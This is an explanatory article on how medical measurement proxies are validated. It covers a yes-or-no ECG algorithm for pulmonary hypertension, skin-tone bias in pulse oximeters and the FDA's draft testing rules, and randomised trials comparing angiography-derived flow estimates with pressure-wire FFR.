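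*This smart ring makes a blood pressure promise Apple and Oura* (Vargas, 2026) describes a $399 ring marketed as giving systolic and diastolic readings without calibration. The ring has no FDA clearance and its clinical results are unpublished, so Vargas advises readers to keep their arm cuff.

### A yes-or-no claim

A manufacturer can also narrow its claim to what the evidence supports. In August 2026 the FDA cleared Tempus ECG-PH, software that looks for signs of pulmonary hypertension, or high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, in an ordinary electrocardiogram (ECG). Doctors usually need a catheter in the right side of the heart to confirm the disease. The software gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the recording shows signs associated with a mean pulmonary artery pressure above 20 mmHg, rather than an estimate of the pressure (Hodson, 2026).

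The clearance covers recordings made at a healthcare facility from patients aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness, fatigue, chest pain or swelling and no known history of the disease. Doctors should not use the software to monitor a patient repeatedly, on recordings made while a pacemaker is driving the heart, or as the only basis for a diagnosis.

These limits exist because the software gives a yes-or-no answer. If treatment lowered a patient's pressure from 45 to 30 mmHg, the correct answer would be "yes" both times, so repeated tests could not show the improvement. Limits of agreement do not apply either, because there is no estimate in mmHg to subtract from the catheter reading. The relevant evidence is how often the answer is right in patients like those named in the clearance.

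Suppose the software is right in 80% of patients with raised pressure and 80% of those without it, and that 100 of every 1,000 patients tested have raised pressure. It would correctly flag 80 patients and wrongly flag 180, so about 31% of positive results would be correct. Of the 740 patients with a negative result, 20 would have raised pressure. At that accuracy, a positive result would justify an ultrasound scan of the heart but not a catheter straight away, and a patient with a negative result who is still breathless would need further tests.

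## Pulse oximetry in use: errors in patients with darker skin

Regulators settled on a test for pulse oximeters long ago, and many devices have passed it, yet oximeters tend to read higher in people with darker skin than in people with lighter skin who have the same amount of oxygen in their blood. Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The FDA issued a safety notice in February 2021 that listed skin pigmentation among the possible causes of error, but its proposal for better tests is still a draft.

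The most dangerous result is occult hypoxaemia, in which the arterial blood is low in oxygen while the oximeter reads normal. Most studies define it as a true saturation (SaO2) below 88% with an oximeter reading (SpO2) of at least 92%, because staff who see 92% would probably not give more oxygen. Staff who see a normal reading also lack the usual reason to take an arterial blood sample, which is the only way to reveal the error.

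### Why pigment can change the reading

In theory, skin pigment should cancel out, because the oximeter divides the pulsing part of each colour's signal by the steady part. If melanin, the main pigment, absorbs half of the red light, it halves both parts and leaves their ratio unchanged.

That cancellation is exact only for light of a single wavelength. Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, point out that a light-emitting diode produces a band of wavelengths and that melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The red light that gets through dark skin is therefore shifted slightly towards longer wavelengths, which deoxygenated haemoglobin absorbs less. Pigment particles also scatter light, probably red more than infrared.

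Putcha and colleagues tested the effect on two pigs of a breed with patches of dark and pale skin, so that the same blood flowed under both. They placed sensors on neighbouring patches and lowered the oxygen in the air the pigs breathed until saturation fell from 100% to about 70%, while taking about ten arterial samples. As saturation fell, the ratio R, from which an oximeter calculates its reading, rose less in dark skin. This difference came from the red signal, since the infrared signal responded almost equally in dark and pale skin.

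Suppose that as saturation falls, R rises 10% less in dark skin than the manufacturer's calibration curve assumes, and that the curve is a straight line. An oximeter that is correct at 97% would show nine-tenths of any fall from there. It would read 86.2% when the true saturation was 85%, and 77.2% when it was 75%. The error is negligible while the patient is well and grows as saturation falls.

All six usable comparisons in the experiment came from two animals, so they are not six independent tests. The sensors measured reflected light, whereas a finger clip measures light that has passed through the finger. Putcha and colleagues also used the same brightness on both kinds of skin, so a weaker signal in dark skin may explain part of the difference.

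### How a pooled score hides a group

Neither the calibration nor the test would reveal such an error if few of the volunteers had dark skin. Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024) report in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* that the FDA's 2013 guidance recommended at least two darkly pigmented participants or 15% of the group, whichever was larger. The international standard for oximeters requires only 10 people and does not specify their skin tone, according to *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026).

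The standard then sums up accuracy in one number, the root mean square of the errors over all readings. For a large group of readings it is

root mean square error = √(mean error² + SD²)

Suppose 85% of the readings come from people for whom a device has no mean error and an SD of 2 percentage points. The other 15% come from people with dark skin, for whom it reads 2 points too high on average with an SD of 2.5. The scores are

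everyone: √(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × (2² + 2.5²)) = 2.2

people with dark skin: √(2² + 2.5²) = 3.2

The FDA's limit is 3, so the device passes, although it would fail if the test included only people with dark skin.

Scoring each group separately would identify this device as inaccurate, but not every harmful one. If the SD of the errors is 2 points in both groups and the device reads 1.5 points too high on average in dark skin, that group's score is 2.5, which still passes. Patients whose true saturation is 92% might be told to seek help if the reading is 94% or lower. With normally distributed errors, the device would read above 94% in 16% of these cases without the 1.5-point error and in 40% with it. The number of missed cases would more than double, while the score would rise only from 2 to 2.5.

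### What hospital blood samples showed

In late 2020, Sjoding and colleagues published a widely noticed study of nearly 50,000 oximeter readings paired with arterial samples, drawn from hospital records. Parr and colleagues give the frequency of occult hypoxaemia in that study as 11.4% for Black patients and 3.4% for White patients. Several groups then repeated the search in other records.

Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, combined five American databases. They matched the first arterial sample from each of 87,971 hospital stays (79,044 patients) with an oximeter reading taken in the five minutes before it. They counted a reading of 88% or more as falsely reassuring if SaO2 was below 88%. This happened to 6.9% of Black patients and 4.9% of White patients.

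Most of those patients were in intensive care. In *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022) studied patients on ordinary wards of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs more than 100 hospitals for US military veterans. They analyzed 30,039 pairs of oximeter readings and arterial blood samples from 2013 to 2019, each pair taken at most ten minutes apart. When the oximeter read 92% or more, SaO2 was below 88% in 19.6% of pairs from Black patients and 15.6% of pairs from White patients.

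Andrist, Nuppnau and colleagues analysed 9,023 paired readings from 1,061 children at one Michigan hospital in *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* (2022). Occult hypoxaemia appeared in 9.6% of the normal oximeter readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from White children.

The gap has the same direction in every study, but its size varies widely. Much of the variation comes from how researchers define and count cases. The following rows all use an SaO2 below 88%.

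| Study | Readings included | What the percentage counts | Black patients | White patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sjoding and colleagues | 92% to 96% | Readings | 11.4% | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| Wong and colleagues | 93% to 96% | Hospital stays | 10.9% | 6.5% | 1.7 |
| Wong and colleagues | 88% or more | Hospital stays | 6.9% | 4.9% | 1.4 |
| Valbuena and colleagues | 92% or more | Readings | 19.6% | 15.6% | 1.3 |
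| Andrist and colleagues | 92% to 96% | Readings | 29.3% | 13.4% | 2.2 |
| Andrist and colleagues | 92% or more | Readings | 9.6% | 5.8% | 1.7 |
| Andrist and colleagues | 92% or more | Children | 21.1% | 15.6% | 1.4 |

Among the children, the gap occurred entirely in readings from 92% to 96%. Above 96%, occult hypoxaemia was equally rare in both groups, at about 2.5%. These higher readings were more than twice as common as those from 92% to 96%, so including them reduces the ratio between the groups' rates. A study limited to readings just above the dangerous range will therefore report a larger disparity than one that includes every normal reading, even if the oximeters are identical.

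Counting children instead of readings raises both percentages, because a single bad reading is enough for a child to be counted and very ill children have many samples taken. It also lowers the ratio between them. Both ways of counting are valid, since a nurse can use the share of bad readings to judge how far to trust any one reading, and a hospital can use the share of children to judge how many of its patients the error affects.

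Parr and colleagues pooled 15 studies with 732,505 pairs of readings from 207,464 hospital patients. They found that occult hypoxaemia was 1.67 times as common in Black patients as in White patients (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 1.90) when counting patients, and 2.31 times as common when counting readings. They rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate.

### Could something else explain the gap?

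All these studies used records from routine care, in which the oximeter reading and the blood sample can be minutes apart. If a patient's saturation falls in that time, a correct reading can look wrong. Valbuena and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap between Black and White patients by shortening the allowed interval. After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, the gap was 4.0 percentage points for pairs up to ten minutes apart and 4.6 points for pairs up to two minutes apart. The gap should have shrunk if delay had caused it.

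Doctors' decisions about whom to sample are harder to rule out. On the veterans' wards, they took fewer than two arterial samples for every 1,000 days on which a patient had oximeter readings. They probably sampled patients whose readings they doubted, which would help explain why 15.6% of normal readings were wrong even in White patients. Valbuena and colleagues applied the rates from sampled patients to 54 million unsampled readings and estimated 573,000 excess cases of occult hypoxaemia in Black patients. That estimate holds only if unsampled patients resemble sampled ones.

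The gap between the groups is more robust than the rates themselves. Valbuena and colleagues argue that selective sampling could produce the gap only if doctors were better at suspecting occult hypoxaemia in Black patients, and they know of no evidence for that. However, in the five databases, White patients had an arterial sample in 5.6% of hospital stays and Black patients in 2.8%. If Black patients had to be sicker before anyone drew blood, those sampled would have had weaker circulation in their fingers and therefore worse readings, which could also explain the gap. Wong and colleagues found similar organ-failure scores in the sampled groups, which counts against this explanation, although more than half of the stays had no score.

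Hospitals that serve more poor and non-White patients may also have sicker patients and worse equipment, and in a study that pools hospitals, these differences could look like an effect of skin color. Adjusting for differences between hospitals barely changed the result in the veterans' data, and the study of children took place in a single hospital, so such differences could not have affected it.

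These records contain race but not skin colour, a weakness that no reanalysis can repair. People who identify as Black have a wide range of skin tones, as do people who identify as White. This variation would normally make a real effect of pigment look smaller. But race is also associated with differences in illness and treatment, which could add to the gap.

### Measuring skin colour with an instrument

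Martin and colleagues avoided most of these weaknesses. During the pandemic, the National Health Service (NHS) in England gave cheap fingertip oximeters to people at home with COVID-19. They tested five of these oximeter models on 903 adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024, deliberately including many patients with darker skin. Staff put two of the oximeters on fingers of the same hand, noted the readings, and immediately drew blood from the patient's arterial line. This gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood measurements from 5,656 blood samples.

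A handheld instrument measured the colour of the skin on the back of the hand. From its readings the researchers calculated the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b)

Here L is the skin's lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, and b is its yellowness. The angle is high for light skin and negative for dark skin. Martin and colleagues compared angles of 46° and −44°, which were typical of the lightest and darkest groups in the study.

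At the same SaO2, the five oximeter models read between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points higher in dark skin. The consequences were much larger than one might expect from differences of that size. The NHS had told patients at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. The table gives the estimated share of readings that were above 94%, and so would have triggered neither step, when SaO2 was actually 92% or lower.

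| Skin tone | Lowest share among the five models | Highest share among the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Light (46°) | 1.2% | 26.9% |
| Dark (−44°) | 7.6% | 62.2% |

Pulse oximeters missed low oxygen 2.3 to 7.1 times as often in people with dark skin, depending on the model. False alarms were less common in this group, as expected if the readings are shifted upward.

The choice of oximeter model mattered as much as skin tone. One model missed 7.6% of cases of low blood oxygen in patients with dark skin, while another missed 26.9% in patients with light skin. But the models that missed the fewest cases tended to read low for everyone, so they gave more false alarms. Valbuena and colleagues suggest that large health systems such as the NHS could buy only oximeters proven equally accurate in Black patients.

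The root mean square error showed no consistent relation to skin tone. All five models read too high when SaO2 was low and too low when it was high, so the upward shift in dark skin made errors larger at low saturations and smaller at high ones. For example, a model that reads 2 points too low in light skin at 98% and 1 point too low in dark skin looks more accurate in dark skin. Two-thirds of the blood samples were above 94%, so the harmless improvements at high saturations could offset the dangerous errors at low ones in the average.

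The patients were critically ill, while the NHS supplied these oximeters to people at home. Poor circulation in the fingers can increase the effect of skin tone, so the errors may be smaller in healthier users. Only 95 blood samples had an SaO2 below 88%, so the estimates of occult hypoxaemia were imprecise. Martin and colleagues did not test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use. They cite a laboratory study of 11 fingertip models in healthy volunteers, nine of which performed worse in people with the darkest skin.

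*Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* (Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study with the same kind of instrument, instead found no evidence that skin tone affected the error. It tested three oximeters on 100 patients in one Brazilian unit. Age did affect the error, with readings rising relative to SaO2 by 0.05 to 0.06 points per year of age, or more than 1.5 points over 30 years.

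The Brazilian study was too small to detect an effect of the size found in the English one, so the two results do not conflict. For two of the three devices, the darkest skin was estimated to raise the reading by about 2 points, with confidence intervals from about −1 to 5. For the third, the estimate was close to zero. When the researchers used skin colour at the fingertip instead, the estimates were in the opposite direction, again within the range of chance. Only 10 patients had dark skin and 6 had light skin, whereas Martin and colleagues had calculated that they needed 900 patients to detect a difference of 1.5 points reliably. The Brazilian laboratory also analysed the blood with electrodes, which suggests that SaO2 was calculated from other measurements rather than measured by a CO-oximeter, and this would have added noise.

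### Why a fixed correction would not be enough

Subtracting a fixed amount from oximeter readings in patients with darker skin would remove little of the error, because the average error is small compared with the scatter. In the recent hospital studies that Parr and colleagues pooled, readings were on average 1.16 points too high in Black patients (SD 4.48) and 0.44 points too high in White patients (SD 3.80). Subtracting 0.7 points from Black patients' readings would bring the averages together but leave nearly all the scatter.

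The error also varies within a single patient. Valbuena and colleagues examined 3,016 days on which a ward patient had two pairs of oximeter and blood readings. When the first pair showed no occult hypoxaemia, the second showed it in 2.5% of White patients and 6.5% of Black patients. Checking the oximeter against a blood sample in the morning is therefore a less reliable guide to its accuracy that afternoon for Black patients than for White patients.

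Parr and colleagues describe another option, a proposal to raise the target reading for all patients from 92–96% to 94–98%. This would protect more people from undetected low oxygen, but some patients would receive oxygen they did not need, and too much oxygen can do harm. Wong and colleagues calculated that a reading of 94% in White patients had the same 5% risk of being falsely reassuring as a reading of 97% in Black patients. Those figures would support separate targets by race, but race is a poor guide to any one patient's skin tone.

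### The evidence on harm

A wrong reading does harm if it delays treatment and the delay makes the patient worse. The evidence is good that wrong readings occur, moderate that they delay treatment, and weak that the delays make patients worse.

Parr and colleagues reviewed two studies of COVID-19 patients that examined delays in care. In the larger, with 8,635 patients, Black patients had 46% higher odds than White patients of needing treatment that the oximeter reading did not indicate. Patients whose need went unrecognised received treatment somewhat more slowly. Their odds of returning to hospital within 30 days were 2.4 times as high, but they were no more likely to die in hospital. In the smaller study, among patients whom doctors eventually recognised as qualifying for treatment, recognition came about two hours later for Black patients than for White patients.

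Other studies link occult hypoxaemia to death. In the five databases, 20.6% of Black patients with a falsely reassuring reading died in hospital, compared with 14.7% of other Black patients. The figures for White patients were 26.1% and 15.0%. But severe illness weakens the pulse in the finger, which makes oximeters less accurate. Wong and colleagues accept that illness could have caused both the wrong readings and the deaths, and that they can't separate this effect from harm caused by delayed care.

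Two of the studies found no clear sign that the link between occult hypoxaemia and bad outcomes was stronger in Black patients. This is weak reassurance, because if each missed case is equally harmful in every patient, the group with more missed cases still suffers more harm. Parr and colleagues judged the evidence on disparities in harm insufficient for firm conclusions. They found no studies of patients outside hospital, where people buy their own oximeters and no one checks the readings against arterial blood.

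### The FDA's draft of January 2025

The FDA took four years to move from its safety notice to a draft proposal. It met with outside advisers in November 2022, published a discussion paper a year later, and met with advisers again in February 2024. The draft recommends testing a device on at least 150 healthy volunteers while researchers lower each person's oxygen saturation in steps to 70%. At least a quarter of the volunteers should be in each of three skin-tone bands, the same quotas the agency later proposed for cuffless blood pressure devices. At least half of the people in the darkest band should have an individual typology angle (ITA) of −50° or lower at the forehead, so that a company can't fill the band with people at its lighter end.

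The volunteers should supply at least 3,000 pairs of readings, with at least 30% in each of the ranges 70% to 80%, 80% to 90% and 90% to 100%. This is a large improvement on hospital data, where low saturations are rare. A device would have to meet three criteria:

1. The root mean square error over everyone is below 3%.
2. The mean error differs between any two skin-tone bands by less than 1.5 points when SaO2 is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70% to 85%.
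3. The mean error changes by less than the same amounts over 100 degrees of ITA, measured where the sensor touches the skin.

The device in the earlier example, which had a mean error of 2 points in people with dark skin and none in others, would now fail if the error occurred at oxygen saturations above 85%.

Martin and colleagues consider a limit of 1.5 points too lenient, because the gaps in their own study were no larger than that, yet one of the five models missed 62% of cases in dark skin. The draft is somewhat stricter than a 1.5-point limit on the measured gap, because the gap's whole confidence interval has to lie below 1.5. If people's average errors differ with an SD of 1.5 points and each band has 50 people, the uncertainty of the gap between two bands is about ±0.6 points, so the measured gap has to be below about 0.9. Under the same assumptions as before, even a device with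 a gap of 0.9 would read above 94% in 29% of dark-skinned patients with a true saturation of 92%, compared with 16% of light-skinned ones.

The test also uses healthy people in a laboratory, but the errors that matter most occur in sick people with weak circulation. The draft deals with weak circulation mainly through bench tests, in which a machine imitates the signal from a finger with a faint pulse, although according to the same draft such machines are not suitable for evaluating SpO2 accuracy. A company could therefore follow the draft without testing its device on anyone who has both dark skin and weak circulation.

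Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues call the FDA's draft a great step forward but warn that it could have unintended negative consequences unless the agency refines it, according to Medical Brief's summary of their article. Undark (2025) reports that Carmel Shachar, who directs a health law clinic at Harvard Law School, is concerned that the draft omits most oximeters sold over the counter. It covers only devices intended for medical purposes. Home users are the fastest-growing part of the market, and the FDA's wellness policy lets companies sell some oxygen sensors without review.

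The draft was still not final in October 2026, 21 months after publication. According to Taylor, it is a second-tier priority and will become final in fiscal 2027 only if resources permit. Final guidance would mainly affect new applications and changed devices, so hospitals would keep using their existing oximeters until they replaced them.

In July 2026 Philips announced that the FDA had cleared a new finger sensor with an accuracy of 1.6% across diverse skin tones (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). That is far better than the 3% limit, but a single pooled score can't show that the sensor is equally accurate for all skin tones. A sensor that read 1.5 points too high for people with dark skin and correctly on average for everyone else would also score 1.6% if a quarter of the readings came from people with dark skin and the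 SD were 1.4 points in all groups.

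## Randomised trials of decisions based on the estimate

Evidence that wrong oximeter readings harm patients is weak because researchers have mostly had to rely on hospital records. For coronary arteries, however, cardiologists have randomly assigned patients to treatment guided by either a computed estimate or a pressure wire.

QFR, which estimates the wire's measurement (FFR) from X-ray images, seemed ready for a randomised trial. In two large validation studies that Scoccia and colleagues review, QFR differed from FFR by −0.01 on average, with an SD of 0.06. The two measurements fell on the same side of the 0.80 threshold in 86.8% of arteries in one study and 92.7% in the other.

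These figures don't show whether patients do as well with QFR as with FFR. Disagreements near the 0.80 cutoff are often harmless, and because FFR is itself a proxy for blood flow, QFR could sometimes be the better guide. But a validation study doesn't show how cardiologists act on a number they only partly trust. Joost Daemen, a cardiologist in Rotterdam, said in TCTMD's *QFR No Match for FFR in Guiding Revascularizations* (2024) that the best method will also depend on how accurately staff can apply it during a procedure, including at three in the morning.

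### How a non-inferiority trial works

QFR spares patients the wire and the adenosine, so it would be useful even if their outcomes were only as good as with FFR. No trial can prove that two outcomes are exactly equal, because every result has some uncertainty. Researchers therefore choose in advance the largest excess of bad outcomes they would accept, called the margin. They then randomly assign patients, count the bad outcomes in each group and calculate

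difference = p₁ − p₂

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

upper limit = difference + 1.645 × standard error

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with a bad outcome under the new and old strategies, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The new strategy is non-inferior if the upper limit is below the margin. With the factor 1.645, a strategy whose true excess equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing. Some trials use 1.96, which halves that chance.

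Suppose the noninferiority margin is 3.4 percentage points and 5% of patients in each group have a bad outcome. With 1,000 patients per group, the upper confidence limit for the difference is 1.6 points, so the new strategy passes. With 100 per group, the limit is 5.1 points, so the strategy fails even though both groups had the same outcomes. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that two strategies are equivalent.

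A margin can also be more lenient than it looks, because the choice of method should hardly affect patients for whom both methods lead to the same decision. *The pressure wire holds its ground* (Collet, Ikeda and Mizukami, 2025) cites an independent evaluation that put the accuracy of software of this kind at about 75%. If the two methods lead to different decisions for a quarter of patients, an overall excess of 3.4 points means an excess of nearly 14 points in that quarter.

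### FAVOR III Europe

FAVOR III Europe enrolled 2,000 patients at 34 hospitals in 11 countries between 2018 and 2023. Two-thirds had stable coronary disease, and the others had recently had an acute episode such as a heart attack. Each had at least one artery that looked 40% to 90% narrowed. The researchers assigned 1,008 patients to QFR and 992 to FFR. The treatment threshold was the usual 0.80 in both groups. The main outcome was death, a heart attack or unplanned revascularisation (a later stent or bypass operation not originally planned) within a year.

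The primary outcome occurred in 67 patients (6.7%) in the QFR group and 41 (4.2%) in the FFR group, a difference of 2.5 percentage points (90% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.2). The upper limit exceeded the margin of 3.4, so the trial did not show that QFR was non-inferior to FFR. The lower limit was above zero, which indicates that patients did worse with QFR, not just that the trial was too small to show non-inferiority. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates over time, was 1.63 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.41).

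The margin was wide for a group with so few events, since it would have allowed a rate of 7.6% with QFR against 4.2% with FFR. If the trial had been four times as large with the same percentages, the upper limit of the confidence interval would have been about 3.3 points, and QFR would have been declared non-inferior despite being clearly worse than FFR. The confidence interval therefore matters as much as the non-inferiority result.

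Heart attacks accounted for most of the difference, occurring in 3.7% of the QFR group and 2.0% of the FFR group. Deaths (1.4% against 1.1%) and unplanned revascularisations (3.3% against 2.5%) were also more common with QFR, but those differences could be due to chance.

QFR also led to more treatment. The median QFR was 0.81 and the median FFR was 0.84, so more arteries fell below the threshold. Doctors treated at least one of the narrowings under study in 54.4% of QFR patients and 45.8% of FFR patients, and implanted 823 stents in the QFR group and 650 in the FFR group. The difference was largest in the circumflex artery, which supplies the side and back of the heart. QFR classified 37.2% of the narrowings there as needing treatment, compared with 15.4% for FFR. Earlier studies had not described this difference, according to the American College of Cardiology. Procedures took a median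 of 46 minutes in both groups.

Andersen, Holm and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative flow ratio versus fractional flow reserve*, followed the same patients for two years. By then, 9.7% of the QFR group and 7.4% of the FFR group had had an event (hazard ratio 1.34, 0.98 to 1.81). The interval now includes 1, but the harm had not faded, as the gap was still 2.3 percentage points. In the second year, 3.2% of each group had an event, and adding equal numbers of later events to both groups brings the hazard ratio closer to 1 without undoing the earlier heart attacks.

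### Extra stents and missed narrowings

There were roughly 37 heart attacks in the QFR group and 20 in the FFR group. Overtreatment is the obvious possible explanation, because a stent can cause a heart attack during the procedure or clot later. Mamas Mamas, a cardiologist who discussed the results when the researchers presented them, expected more stent-related events in a group with more stents. But heart attacks related to the procedure explain little of the difference, since there were 10 in the QFR group and 7 in the FFR group.

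Overtreatment also can't explain the QFR group's higher event rate among patients who received no treatment for the narrowings under study. In *Coronary revascularisation deferral based on quantitative flow ratio or fractional flow reserve*, Andersen, Holm and colleagues compared 433 such patients from the QFR group with 511 from the FFR group. Within a year, 24 (5.6%) of the QFR patients and 14 (2.8%) of the FFR patients had an event. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the hazard ratio was 2.07 (1.07 to 4.03).

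If QFR read a little lower than FFR in every artery, patients left untreated based on QFR would have had milder disease than those left untreated based on FFR, and they should have done better. Their worse results suggest that QFR ranked some patients incorrectly by severity and missed narrowings that needed a stent.

Missed narrowings explain only part of the difference in events between the groups. The QFR group had 26 more events than the FFR group, and 10 of them were among the patients left untreated. The other 16 were among the remaining patients, most of whom had a narrowing treated. Their event rate was 7.5% with QFR and 5.6% with FFR.

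The comparison of untreated patients is weaker evidence than the trial itself. Randomisation made the two full groups similar, but QFR and FFR then selected different patients to leave untreated. There were only 38 events, and the largest difference was in unplanned revascularisation (17 patients against 9). Doctors knew which method they had used, so when a patient returned with chest pain, they may have been quicker to re-examine an artery that only the experimental method had cleared. That bias is less likely to affect heart attacks, of which there were 10 and 7 in these patients.

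Andersen and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, counting only QFR patients whose untreated arteries had values above 0.85. The event rate was 4.1%, compared with 2.8% for FFR, and the hazard ratio was 1.49 (interval 0.71 to 3.13). This interval is too wide to show whether the rule would make QFR safe.

### The same artery, analysed twice

An unreliable estimate would lead to unnecessary stents and missed narrowings. Kristensen, Holm and colleagues tested the repeatability of QFR in a substudy called REPEAT-QFR, reported in *Repeatability and quality assessment of QFR in the FAVOR III Europe trial*. Two specialists in a central laboratory recalculated QFR for 1,191 arteries without knowing the values that hospital staff had obtained during the procedure.

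The two QFR values differed by only 0.02 on average, but the limits of agreement ran from −0.26 to 0.29. They fell on the same side of 0.80 in 72% of arteries, and their rank correlation was 0.58. The limits imply that the differences had an SD of about 0.14, more than twice the SD of 0.06 between QFR and pressure-wire FFR in the earlier validation studies. The two QFR values in the trial therefore agreed less well with each other than QFR had agreed with FFR in those studies.

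If the hospital and laboratory values had independent errors of the same size, each error would have an SD of about 0.10. An artery with a true FFR of 0.70 would then have a 16% chance of a reading above 0.80, compared with 2% for the earlier proxy with an SD of 0.05. Errors this large can cause wrong decisions well outside the range of FFR in which a wrong decision matters little.

Repeatability had been better under other conditions. *Reproducibility of Quantitative Flow Ratio* (Campo and Erriquez, 2022) reports an SD of 0.08 when several people analysed the same images, and reproducibility ranged from high to poor depending on the person. Kristensen and colleagues found more variation with poor images, poor analyses and more advanced coronary disease. Differences between the patients in these studies could explain part of the gap in repeatability.

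The laboratory's median QFR was 0.84, the same as the median FFR in the other group, while the hospitals' median was 0.81. Some of the extra stenting may therefore have come from how hospital staff did the analysis. But operators needed experience of at least 30 cases and had to submit 15 for feedback, according to TCTMD. Kristensen and colleagues rated 92% of the hospital analyses as acceptable or better.

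Lansky (2026), in *QFR in clinical practice*, asks whether the algorithm or its use at the bedside is at fault. The REPEAT-QFR data can't fully settle this, because they compare one QFR value with another. The patients were in the QFR group, so they had no wire reading to show which value was closer to the truth. Niels Ramsing Holm, the trial's senior author, told TCTMD that he suspected both the software and variation between operators.

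Even large errors do not easily account for the whole result. If QFR and FFR would have led to different decisions in a quarter of patients, an overall difference of 2.5 percentage points means that the choice of method caused an event within a year in 10 of every 100 of those patients. That is a lot for decisions that mostly concern moderate narrowings, so chance or bias probably added to the effect of the errors.

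### A different comparator in China

Three years before the European trial reported, FAVOR III China had found better outcomes with QFR. It randomly assigned 3,825 patients at 26 hospitals to treatment guided by QFR or by a cardiologist's visual judgement of the X-ray images. After one year, 5.8% of the QFR group and 8.8% of the visual-judgement group had died, had a heart attack or needed another procedure because of poor blood supply (hazard ratio 0.65, 0.51 to 0.83). After two years, the rates were 8.5% and 12.5%, according to Triantafyllis and colleagues.

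Bias is a less likely explanation for this result because the researchers blinded patients to their group. *Virtual Hemodynamic Assessment of Coronary Lesions* reports that every patient wore headphones playing music, and that the procedure paused for ten minutes in both groups for a real or sham QFR calculation.

The two trials have opposite results because they compared QFR with different methods. In China, QFR led doctors to treat fewer narrowings than they would have treated by eye. In Europe, it led them to treat more than they would have with the wire. The European investigators suggest that QFR is better than the eye but worse than the wire. If so, a hospital that never uses the wire could gain from QFR, while one that routinely uses the wire would lose by switching.

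That ranking is still tentative because it combines two trials with different patients and different software. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* notes that the Chinese trial used a QFR program from Pulse Medical in Shanghai, while the European trial used one from Medis in the Netherlands. In China, 58.1% of patients had unstable angina without signs of heart muscle damage, whereas most of the European patients had stable disease.

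The choice of comparator also affected guidelines. In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology gave QFR its strongest class of recommendation for assessing intermediate narrowings, largely because of the Chinese trial. FAVOR III Europe reported later that year. The Chinese trial had not tested whether QFR could replace the wire, so it did not support reading the recommendation that way.

### Two computed estimates that passed

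In March 2026 two further trials found image-based estimates noninferior to wire measurements. *Angiography-Based Physiology to Guide Coronary Revascularization* (Daemen, van der Eijk and colleagues, 2026) reports the first, FAST III, which tested vessel fractional flow reserve (vFFR) in 2,211 patients at 37 European sites. vFFR also uses a three-dimensional model of the artery. Death, a heart attack or any revascularisation occurred in 80 patients in the vFFR group and 79 in the wire-based FFR group, or 7.5% of each. The difference was −0.02 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.25 to 2.21, which was below the noninferiority margin of 3.0.

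The second trial, ALL-RISE, tested FFRangio, which uses artificial intelligence to help analyse the images. The American College of Cardiology's *ALL-RISE* (2026) reports results for 1,930 patients in five countries. There were 64 events with FFRangio (6.9%) and 65 with the pressure wire (7.1%). The non-inferiority margin was 3.5 percentage points, and the upper confidence limit of the difference works out at about 2 points.

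The table compares the four trials. In the last two columns, the first figure is for the group guided by the estimate.

| Trial | Estimate | Compared with | Events within a year | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVOR III China | QFR, Pulse Medical | Judging images by eye | 5.8% v 8.8% | Fewer narrowings with QFR |
| FAVOR III Europe | QFR, Medis | FFR | 6.7% v 4.2% | 54.4% v 45.8% of patients |
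| FAST III | vFFR | FFR | 7.5% v 7.5% | 45% v 36% of patients |
| ALL-RISE | FFRangio | FFR or a resting pressure ratio | 6.9% v 7.1% | 44.3% v 35.4% of narrowings |

All three estimates led to treatment about nine percentage points more often than the wire did. Only QFR was followed by more events, which is further evidence that extra stents alone did not cause the European result.

The extra stents brought no visible benefit either. In FAST III, doctors treated about nine more patients in every 100 under vFFR than under the wire, and one-year outcomes were the same. If the wire had been missing narrowings that needed a stent, treating them should have prevented some events, so the estimates probably led to some unnecessary stents. However, a year may be too short to see a benefit, and these trials did not count relief from chest pain in their main outcome. The meta-analysis *Angiography-derived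 versus wire-based fractional flow reserve for guiding coronary revascularization* raises another possible reason for the extra stents, which is that doctors who trust an estimate less than the wire may be readier to place a stent in a borderline case.

The estimates made procedures easier. FFRangio shortened them from 42 minutes to 39, and vFFR from 60.9 to 55.8. In FAST III, 3.7% of vFFR patients and 6.0% of FFR patients had a complication during the procedure, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FAST III* (2026). A hospital choosing vFFR would have fewer complications and need no adenosine, but it would place more stents.

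Both trials were open-label, like FAVOR III Europe, and companies that sell the technology helped pay for FAST III. In ALL-RISE the sponsor helped choose and monitor the sites, according to the American College of Cardiology's longer *ALL-RISE* article (2026). The trial excluded patients with higher-risk anatomy or severe weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber. Its comparator was also less uniform, because 44.5% of patients in the wire group had a pressure ratio measured at rest, without adenosine. ALL-RISE therefore compares FFRangio with the way cardiologists use pressure wires in practice, not with FFR alone.

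### Why QFR failed and the others passed

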